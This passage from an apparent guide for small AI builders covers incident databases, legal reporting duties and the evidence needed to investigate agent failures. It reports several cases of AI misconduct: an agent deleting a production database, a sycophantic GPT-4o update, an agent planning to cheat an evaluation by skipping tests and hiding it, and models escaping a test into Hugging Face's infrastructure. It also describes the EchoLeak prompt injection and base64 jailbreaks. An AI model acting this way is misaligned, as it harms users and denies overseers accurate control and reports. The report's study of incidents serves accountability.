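Some errors push the estimate up instead. AIM can record late articles about an old incident as a new event, and two databases may describe one incident so differently that a researcher misses the match. If the researcher overlooked 5 of the 20 shared incidents in the first example, the estimate would rise from 60 to 80. The researcher would also have to include AIM's hazards, because the OECD's definitions class near misses as hazards. Careful matching by hand can fix most of these problems, but it can't account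 for incidents that never reached the news.

Adding AIAAIC as a third list would help little for the same reason. Using MIT's tracker as the second list would be worse. All its incidents come from AIID, so m equals n2 and the formula returns AIID's total, implying that no incidents were missed. A useful second list has to come from people who learn about incidents in some other way, such as model providers' support staff.

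### Near misses and faults that many products share

Even if a small builder publishes a careful account of a near miss, AIID may not create an incident record for it. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a near harm counts only if something independent of the system prevented the damage. A robot moving dangerously until a worker cuts the power is a near harm, but it usually isn't one if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard prevented the damage.

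It is unclear how this rule would apply if an agent deleted something and the builder reversed the deletion because of Railway's new 48-hour delay. The delay is independent of the model, but it is built into Railway's API, which AIID lists among the systems involved in the PocketOS case, so an editor could reasonably reject the event. The same deletion would probably qualify if a Railway engineer had happened to notice the request and stopped it.

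The rules also exclude some of the most useful evidence a builder could offer. They normally class a wrong answer that no one relies on, or a statistic with no identifiable cases behind it, as an "issue" rather than an incident. For example, a builder could sample its own chatbot's conversations and report that the chatbot invents a policy in 2% of them. Another builder using the same model would learn more from that figure than from one customer's story, but only the story could become an incident.

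Without these rules, two overworked editors would have to consider every chatbot error posted online. A collection of specific, documented events is also easier to trust. But because of the rules, AIID is better at recording the damage from a fault than at showing how common the fault is.

AIID partly addresses repeated failures by recording them as "variants". A variant is a separate incident that involves the same AI system as one already in the database and has similar causes and harm. McGregor and colleagues proposed the category because people couldn't investigate and classify every event when one system kept making the same mistake. Editors list variants under the first incident. Unlike other incidents, variants don't need a report outside AIID, so a builder could add a case that no journalist had noticed. McGregor and colleagues hoped to collect many inputs that had led to harm, which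 companies could use to test their products.

Variants sound well suited to two hundred support bots that run on one model and all tend to invent policies. Paeth and colleagues note, with this kind of problem in mind, that even a small rate of invented answers can affect thousands of people once a model has millions of users. But a variant can be added only after one of the failures has been recorded as an ordinary incident, which usually takes press coverage. The variants section of the PocketOS entry is empty.

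The requirement that variants involve the same system is a bigger difficulty. In 2022, McGregor and colleagues gave whole models, including GPT-3, as examples of systems, which suggests that failures in different products built on one model could be variants of each other. The 2026 guide defines a system more broadly, so that it can include tools, data, human operators and workflows as well as a model. By that definition, two builders' support bots may be different systems even if the same model generates all their replies.

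Atherton and McGregor also advise against calling one incident a variant of another if the system in either is unknown. AIID doesn't name the developer of the model behind Cursor's support bot, so if another builder's bot also invented a policy, an editor would probably just link the two as related incidents. To show that they shared a fault, the editor would need at least the name and version of each model, which a customer who receives a wrong email has no way to find out.

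## When must a small builder report an incident by law?

A legal duty to report could reveal incidents that no journalist hears about, but laws written specifically for AI currently place almost no such duty on small builders. The EU's law is the broadest, but its reporting rule covers only certain uses of AI, and the provisions that define those uses don't apply until December 2027. US state laws target companies that train the largest models. A small builder is more likely to have to report an incident under older laws on personal data, product security or medical devices, whether or not AI caused the problem.

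### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
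- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list resembles the OECD's definition of an AI incident but requires more severe harm. Near misses don't count, because the harm has to have happened.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to apply the definition. An AI system can cause harm indirectly, through someone who relies on it, such as a bank that refuses a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly rated the applicant as unreliable. A breach of fundamental rights counts only if it interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its purpose, though it also matters whether the owner can restore it.

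This rule probably wouldn't have covered PocketOS's loss, even if Railway had never recovered the data. A permanently deleted database might meet the property test, but a coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system.

### Who reports, and how quickly

The provider of the AI system has the duty to report. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A builder can therefore be the system provider even if another company, the model provider, owns the model inside the product.

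The system provider reports to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. The European Union's *Article 73* sets three deadlines, which run from when the company becomes aware of the incident:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach that harms people's shared interests in several EU countries;
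- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for any other serious incident.

These are the latest deadlines. The company must report as soon as it finds that the AI system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood it did. It may send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

The company must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. The European Commission includes software updates and changes to log files among the alterations to consider. A small builder whose product is misbehaving will usually want to rewrite the product's instructions within the hour, but it may have to notify the authority first.

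A business that uses a high-risk system, called its deployer, must also report any serious incident it identifies. It must immediately inform the system provider, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the system provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. If a two-person company doesn't check its inbox over a weekend, a customer could report the incident to the regulator before the company responds.

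### When a builder's product is high-risk

The Act has two groups of high-risk systems. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education. The second is AI that is either a product regulated under the laws in Annex I, such as a toy or medical device, or a safety component of one.

A builder can belong to the first group without training a model. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, compares two uses of Microsoft's Copilot. A recruiter who uses it to translate or summarise CVs, but judges the candidates personally, is only a deployer. A company that uses Copilot Studio to build an agent that scores, ranks and shortlists candidates may become the provider of a high-risk system.

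Some tools for sensitive uses are exempt because they do only narrow or preparatory work, such as putting CVs into a searchable database. The builder must still document why the exemption applies and register the tool in an EU database. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission interprets the exemption narrowly in its draft guidelines. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and regulators would assess an AI agent as a whole even if each of its steps looked minor.

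Under the same draft, prohibiting high-risk uses in the terms of service would not keep a product from counting as high-risk if its documentation or marketing makes such a use reasonably foreseeable. A builder who advertises a general office assistant with a picture of ranked job applicants may therefore have a high-risk product. These guidelines were still a draft in July 2026.

A builder in this position can't investigate everything alone, so the Act requires the builder and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply. This could eventually give builders a contractual right to assistance, which they usually lack today. But the requirement applies only to high-risk products, so it doesn't help the maker of an ordinary support chatbot.

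### A reporting rule that took effect without its definitions

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

Article 73's duty to report serious incidents has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus delayed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out that duties the Omnibus doesn't address keep their original dates.

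But Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the provision that defines those systems has been postponed. So have the deployer's duty to inform the provider and the rules on when another company becomes the provider. The most natural reading is that nobody has to file an Article 73 report until December 2027, because no system is legally high-risk before then. The Omnibus doesn't say this explicitly, so a builder who has a serious incident in recruitment or lending before that date should ask the national authority.

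Some products may stay outside the rule for much longer. The Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. This could decide whether the Act applies to many small products, since model providers regularly retire old models and builders then have to switch.

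The Commission's guidance is also late. The Act required it by August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft and a reporting template that September and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The final version had still not appeared in late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and it seems not to have appeared since. The 24-hour limit for deployers and the large-scale test for fundamental rights could therefore still change.

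The EU AI Act's concessions to smaller firms do not exempt them from reporting incidents or extend the deadlines in Article 73. Small firms may use a simpler form for their technical documentation, and regulators must accept a quality management system in proportion to the company's size. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus extends several such concessions to firms with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in annual turnover.

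Fines are also lower for small firms. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives the maximum fine for failing to report as €15 million or 3% of annual turnover. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a builder with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €30,000.

Where a report goes depends on who owns the model. If one company makes both the model and the high-risk product, it generally reports to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. A builder who uses someone else's model normally reports to a national authority. Reports about two hiring tools with the same model and the same fault could therefore go to different authorities. National authorities must pass serious incidents on to the Commission, which could connect the cases if both reports name the model. But in July 2026 only a few countries,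 including Ireland and Italy, had told the Commission who their contact point was.

### What model providers must track

A separate part of the Act covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. The Act already requires these companies to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay".

A voluntary code of practice sets out how a model provider can comply. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the code's ninth commitment requires companies that sign to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases. They must also give downstream developers, users and others a clear way to report incidents to them. The model provider has between 2 and 15 days to inform the authorities, depending on the incident's severity. It must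 send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The reporting channel is the most useful part for a small builder because it lets the builder's report reach the regulator through the company that understands the model. But the institute's summary mentions no duty to reply to the builder or share what an investigation finds. The commitment covers serious incidents, so an invented refund policy wouldn't qualify. The institute found no published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI in a review that cites documents up to October 2025.

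OpenAI has since filed reports. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) says the Commission confirmed in September that it had received one about the wiki. The Commission didn't disclose when OpenAI had sent it. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) says OpenAI also told the AI Office about a July incident in which its models escaped a test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

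Both cases also point to gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that outside researchers discovered the wiki incident, not OpenAI or the AI Office. This matters a great deal to builders, because they and their customers are often the outsiders who notice a problem. The model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one that OpenAI had never released, but the duty to report begins when a company puts a model on the market. This gap matters less to builders, who by definition use models that are on the market.

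### California, New York and Illinois

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI. Three American states have passed laws since.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

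- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one event;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

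A builder who rents a model does not train it, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far too little computing to reach the computing threshold. The reporting duty has no revenue threshold, so it could apply to a start-up with few sales but enough investment to train a very large model. The law's additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

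SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for both developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. A small builder can use it, but only for the four kinds of event above, which exclude nearly everything that goes wrong in a small product. The public would learn little from the reports, because developers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the office is to publish only anonymised, combined information once a year, starting in 2027.

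A five-person company that builds on a rented model is far below the thresholds in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act requires large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's law is similar. It is also the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

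There is no equivalent U.S. federal law. A bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477), reached the House of Representatives on 25 June 2026, but it creates no duties unless Congress passes it.

### China's rule on unlawful content

China's rule is more likely to affect a small builder. Under Article 14 of its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, a provider that discovers unlawful content must promptly remove it, adjust or retrain the model where necessary, and report the matter to the authorities. It must also report users who misuse the service. The Measures define a provider by the service it offers, regardless of who trained the model, so they appear to cover a small company that runs a chatbot for the Chinese public through another firm's API.

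The Future of Life Institute describes this as a system for controlling information rather than catching catastrophic failures. The rule is about what the AI generates, so a chatbot that produces prohibited political content would clearly trigger a report, but one that deletes a customer's files might not.

### Older laws that apply anyway

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, probably creates the most common reporting duty for small builders. A personal data breach is a security failure, whether or not a hacker caused it, that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The organisation that decides how to use the data must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell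 the people affected. A builder who only handles data for a client must tell the client without undue delay. The deadline could change, because amendments to the GDPR were going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. American states have their own data breach laws.

Product security has been subject to a newer duty since 11 September 2026. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU must report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

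- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for a severe incident.

A company files once, through an online platform that sends the report to the relevant national cybersecurity teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). A coding tool that customers install is clearly covered, but a chatbot that runs only on a website may not be. If attackers were using hidden instructions in web pages to make an installed agent leak passwords, its maker could have only a day to send the first warning.

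Other duties depend on the industry. Under another EU law, NIS2, organisations in important sectors such as energy and water must send a warning within 24 hours of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Banks and other financial firms have their own rules. These duties usually fall on the builder's client, but the client will need facts from the builder and may set a shorter deadline in their contract.

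One event can trigger several of these laws. The European Commission acknowledges the overlap in its draft guidance and promises to explain later how the duties interact. The Act already removes some duplication. If an equivalent law covers the provider of a system listed in Annex III, Article 73 requires a report only for breaches of fundamental rights. For instance, a lender would report a system failure under the financial rules, but would report under Article 73 if its model systematically rejected applicants from minority neighbourhoods.

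### Four cases

The table below applies these rules to four invented incidents. Each builder is small, uses another company's model and sells in the EU. The health app is also available in the US.

| Incident | Who must hear of it | By when | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot gives false refund terms | Nobody, under the incident laws | No deadline | Only if someone chooses to publicise it |
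| A CV-screening tool rejects applicants because of their ethnicity | Probably nobody before 2 December 2027. After that, the employer informs the builder and the authorities, and the builder informs the national authority | Employer: immediately (24 hours in the draft guidance). Builder: 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement | Not through the report |
| A user dies after following a health app's advice | The medical device regulator, if the app is a medical device. Otherwise probably nobody | EU: 10 days. US: generally 30 days | In the US, usually through the FDA's public database. Otherwise not through any report |
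| A coding agent deletes a client's data | The client, if the data is personal. The client may then have to inform the data protection authority | Builder: without undue delay. Client: 72 hours | The people affected must hear of it if the risk to them is high |

The shop chatbot isn't high-risk, and stating the wrong refund policy is neither a data breach nor a security incident. Since August 2026, customers in the EU generally have a right to know that they are talking to an AI system, but the incident laws don't entitle them to be told that it has been giving wrong answers. Those laws wouldn't have required Cursor to tell customers about its support bot's wrong answers either.

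The CV tool is the clearest high-risk case. The draft guidance gives recruitment systems that exclude people by gender or ethnicity as an example of a reportable breach. But a tool that rejects three people at one small employer might not meet the large-scale test. A builder with clients in several countries could face a 2-day deadline instead of the usual 15 days. The authority must inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, but Article 73 doesn't require anyone to tell the rejected applicants.

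The health app builder's duty to report depends on what the app is for. An app that diagnoses illness is probably a medical device, while one that offers general tips on sleep and diet probably isn't. If the app is a device, the builder reports the death under medical device law, and Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. If it isn't, the builder may have no duty to report even a death, unless the app falls under another high-risk use such as emergency triage. The builder could still tell the model provider, which might then have to inform the AI Office.

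When the coding agent deletes a database, the duty to report depends more on what the database contained than on why the agent deleted it. Loss of customer records is a personal data breach even if nobody stole them. If the client restores everything from a backup within minutes, the risk to people may be low enough that the client needn't notify the authority. If the agent is a product that the client installed, the Cyber Resilience Act may also apply, though it is debatable whether an agent's bad guess counts as a security incident. If the agent destroyed only source code, the builder might not have to tell any authority, however much the loss cost the client.

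## What evidence does the builder hold, and what can only the model provider supply?

A company that reports a serious incident under the EU AI Act must also investigate it, and a builder with no duty to report still needs to know what to repair. But the builder can't see changes to the model or to the computers that run it, and model providers' own accounts show that such changes can affect products for weeks before even the provider understands why.

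### Three kinds of cause

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt a method that aviation uses to study human error. It treats an accident as the end of a chain of causes, from an organisation's practices down to one person's mistake. For AI agents, they divide the causes into three groups:

- **System factors** are parts of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the learning methods, the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools.
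- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular use, such as a vague task, a tool with too many permissions or a web page with false information.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in how the agent handled the task. It may miss a piece of information, misinterpret it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly.

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. One incident can involve all three groups. At PocketOS, the token's broad permissions were a contextual factor, the lack of an effective check on the agent's commands was a system factor, and the guess about the staging environment was a cognitive error. Three different companies could each have fixed one of these.

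The groups are useful because the same bad output can have several causes. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that looks up each customer's orders through an API. The API limits how many requests it accepts, so sometimes the agent can't get the order history and gives generic advice. The customer may blame the model. A log of the API's responses would show the refused request, and the builder could ask for a higher limit.

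If the log shows that the order history did arrive, the builder has to check whether the scaffolding cut it short before it reached the model, which would be a system factor. If the model received all of it and still gave generic advice, the error was cognitive. The builder can't use the customer's complaint to tell these cases apart.

### Who has which records

According to Ezell and colleagues, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the AI system and sometimes access to it, and information about the tools. The table below shows who would usually have each item in an arrangement like PocketOS's, with a separate builder, tool maker, model provider and host. "If logged" means the company handles the information but may not keep it.

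| Evidence | Builder | Tool maker | Model provider | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the builder's own rules | Yes | If logged | If logged | No |
| The tool's standing instructions | Rarely | Yes | If logged | No |
| The tool's scaffolding code | Rarely | Yes | No | No |
| The model's written reasoning | Sometimes, in part | Sometimes, in part | If logged | No |
| Commands the agent sent | If logged | If logged | If logged | Those that reached it |
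| What the credential allowed | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Model version and settings | Only what it chose or was told | Most of it | Yes | No |
| Training data and methods | No | No | Yes | No |
| Changes to the servers that run the model | No | No | Yes | No |

A builder who writes its own agent also holds the evidence in the tool maker's column, which puts it in a much stronger position. The host's records are valuable because they show which commands actually arrived, regardless of what the agent or its user later wrote about them.

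Public information can leave the cause of a fault unclear even after the company has fixed it. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's own, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These failures could call for different repairs. To find out which occurred, an investigator would need the logs, the model's reasoning and a record of what Microsoft changed.

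### Faults that a builder could not have found

The bottom rows of the table matter most when a product gets worse though the builder has changed nothing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes such a period in August and September 2025, when the systems that run Claude had three overlapping faults.

From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The system normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the most likely ones, but a third fault, a compiler bug, could exclude the most likely token.

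A careful builder would have struggled to detect the first fault. Suppose it noticed a bad answer in mid-August and ran the same prompt 20 more times. If each run had an independent 0.8% chance of reaching a wrong server, the chance that none of them reached one was 0.992^20, or about 85%. The builder would probably have dismissed the bad answer as a fluke or started rewriting a prompt that was fine.

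The effect also depended on which platform the builder used to access the model. The misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults affected neither platform. Two builders using the same model and the same instructions could have had different experiences.

Anthropic found the faults hard to diagnose too. The first complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic's tests didn't detect the problem. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, especially those that hadn't been submitted as feedback. A builder who sends in the failing conversation may therefore give the provider evidence its engineers could not otherwise have examined.

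Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers a second episode, in March and April 2026. This time the company traced the complaints to three changes in its own products:

- It lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering.
- A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.
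- A new line in the system prompt told the model to keep its text short, which made its coding worse.

The changes affected Claude Code, Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit that builders use to make their own agents, but not the API, which builders use to call the model directly. A builder who used the kit could therefore have had a worse product even though the model was the same.

Users' own logs did reveal this problem in outline. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her analysis, but the symptoms match closely. She could tell from her files that the behaviour had changed, but connecting the change to particular releases required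 Anthropic's records.

Few small builders have enough sessions to detect a small drop in performance. In one of Anthropic's tests, an instruction to be brief lowered performance by 3%. A builder whose product normally passes 80% of its tests would need roughly 2,900 runs before such a change and another 2,900 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 77%, at the usual 5% significance level.

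Other causes lie in the model's training. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update after three days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early explanation. Several training changes that each looked beneficial may together have weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. One of these changes rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up.

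OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its account concerns ChatGPT and doesn't mention any effect on products built through the API. But if a similar change reached a builder's product, the builder could measure the flattery but would have no way to discover the training reward that caused it.

All these explanations come from the companies responsible, and outsiders can't check them against the underlying records. They do include some embarrassing details, such as OpenAI's acknowledgment that it released the update even though some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

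During an incident, a builder normally has much less information. When GPT-6.1 Sol's performance declined on 27 October 2026, OpenAI's first notice listed three affected parts of the API, and the company promised an update when it knew more (*6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, 2026). A builder could at least have used the notice's timestamp to decide which of its own logs to save.

### How evidence disappears

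Model providers don't keep logs indefinitely. According to Ezell and colleagues, in May 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero data retention, under which the provider stores nothing unless the law requires it. These terms change, so a builder has to check its current contract.

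The default 30-day retention period can be too short. The first of Anthropic's 2025 faults began on 5 August, and the company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), announced the full explanation on 17 September. If a builder then asked about a strange answer from 10 August, the conversation would have been 38 days old, and Anthropic would already have deleted it under the default terms.

Zero retention makes the builder's copy even more important. A company that handles medical or legal documents has good reason to want zero retention, but it leaves the provider with no record of what the model received or produced. If the product then goes wrong and the builder kept no log either, nobody can reconstruct the event.

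Model names can also be ambiguous. Providers often offer a general name that points to the current version, alongside names for fixed versions. Developers can prevent unannounced changes by choosing a fixed version, which they call pinning. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so the name alone doesn't identify which version gave an answer.

Pinning a model version has limits. Anthropic's faults in 2025 were in its servers, not the model, so a builder who had pinned Sonnet 4 would have recorded the same version throughout. In the 2026 episode, the useful details were the agent software version and the effort setting. A log should therefore include the date and time, the software version and all settings, as well as the model's name.

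Many models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer or act, but the builder may never receive them. Ezell and colleagues list these steps among the records that people outside the companies running the agent may be unable to see. The builder would then know that the agent sent a command, but not what it wrote just before.

Ezell and colleagues recommend storing the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers. Companies could keep everything for an initial period, and keep it longer when something needs investigation or when the agent does risky work such as spending money. For each tool, they would also record how the agent got access, what errors occurred and the tool's state before and after each use.

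They also suggest linking to archived copies of a tool's public documentation from the time of the incident. This takes almost no effort and can settle an argument. A copy of Railway's pages saved on the day of the deletion could have shown which kinds of token Railway documented then.

Sidhu and colleagues add two items to the list, a dated record of every configuration change and a log format that reveals tampering. They acknowledge that such logs conflict with privacy, because storing less about users makes incidents harder to trace. Even logs without names can sometimes identify people. A reasonable compromise for a small builder is to delete most conversations on a schedule but keep any session that a customer or employee has questioned.

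### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

After an incident, the builder may ask the agent why it acted as it did. The model generates its reply from the text in the session at that point, which may still include the earlier commands. It has no separate record of the computation that produced them. The reply may be correct, but it would probably sound just as confident if it were wrong.

The question can also influence the reply. Ezell and colleagues note that training on users' feedback can reward agreeable answers instead of correct ones. If an angry founder asks an agent why it broke the rules, a full apology is the agreeable answer, whether or not breaking the rules explains the event. This is one reason to be cautious about the text that Crane called a confession.

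Anthropic's 2026 bug shows how such an explanation can lose its basis. In the affected sessions, the software kept removing the model's earlier reasoning while the agent worked. Anthropic says the agent increasingly lacked any memory of why it had chosen its actions. If a user had asked about an earlier edit, the agent could still have given a fluent reason, but it would have had to infer that reason from whatever remained in the session.

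Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and others in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning included a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests. But Baker and others also found that models could learn to hide the behaviour when training penalised such thoughts. In 2023, Turpin and others showed that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer. An incriminating line is therefore worth following up, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the model did nothing wrong.

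A builder can still treat the agent's explanation as a hypothesis to test. At PocketOS, an investigator with the logs could check whether the agent's reasoning before the command included the guess about the staging environment. They could then repeat the task many times on a disposable copy of the system, with and without a clear label marking the volume as production data. If the label greatly reduced the number of deletions, the explanation would look more credible.

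These experiments need the same model version, settings and tools as the original event. Once the provider retires that version, the builder can only test its successor, which may behave differently.

### Getting the provider to investigate

Most providers have some way to receive complaints. Ezell and colleagues mention that people who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the logs. Anthropic's coding tool has a feedback command, and the company said that people who used it, or who posted specific, reproducible examples online, helped it find the 2026 faults. A builder should therefore save any identifier that the provider returns with a request, and send it in before the provider's logs expire.

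In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya found email addresses, forms and community portals at various providers, but little public information about how providers respond to reports. They also write that a provider may lack data on how products use its model, while the builder has that data but may be unable to share it because of privacy rules or competition. Without agreed responsibilities, each company can easily blame another.

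Sidhu and colleagues looked for such arrangements in the published safety frameworks of eleven developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six clearly mentioned reporting channels and eight bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding problems. About half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA clearly mentioned what the researchers call "downstream attribution".

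That last result is less useful to builders than it sounds. The survey doesn't define the term, but Microsoft seems to qualify because it sells a service for monitoring AI applications, and NVIDIA because it watermarks its models' output so that people can trace its source. A watermark might help identify the model behind an anonymous support bot, but neither measure gives a builder the right to have an incident investigated.

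The survey also covers only what companies publish in these frameworks, and Sidhu and colleagues caution that it doesn't capture everything the companies do internally. Some of the classifications are debatable. For instance, the survey records no reporting channel for xAI but describes an xAI programme through which outsiders can report security issues. The counts are better evidence of what developers choose to emphasise than of what a builder would experience.

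Many of the reporting channels were designed for security researchers. Someone who finds a way to steal data through a model has an obvious place to report it and may get paid. A builder whose chatbot invents refund terms has also found a flaw, but it may not qualify for a bounty, and a single example looks like ordinary model error. The channel for serious incidents under the EU's code of practice wouldn't cover it. Ezell and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Longpre and others, consider some of the emerging processes for reporting AI incidents underdeveloped.

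Builders also have reason to report a flaw in a model that the provider is about to replace, because the next model may have the same flaw. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless case, in which its models mentioned goblins and similar creatures far too often. OpenAI found that a training reward had favoured these words, so it removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had already begun to train GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the "Nerdy" personality that OpenAI had retired to reduce the problem.

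Some flaws also appear in models from different companies. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that several AI systems would comply with harmful requests they normally refused if the user encoded the text in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. If a builder finds a weakness like this, others may need to know about it besides the provider of its current model. The builder can also save the inputs that triggered the failure and run them on every new model before switching its customers over.

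## What should a public post-incident report contain?

A builder who has saved the right evidence still has to decide what to publish. Several organisations have drawn up lists of fields for AI incident reports, and a small company could start from any of them. But they wrote the lists mainly for regulators and policymakers, who want to count and compare incidents. Other builders usually want to know whether the same thing could happen to their own products.

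### Five lists of fields

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) compiled the OECD's list in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They began with 88 possible criteria from four resources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of the four resources and added 19 to fill gaps.

Only 7 of these 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date and the system's name and version are optional. This makes sense for a reporting system open to anyone, since a harmed customer may not know which model was involved. But a builder could also omit these details, which other builders most need, and still meet the OECD's requirements.

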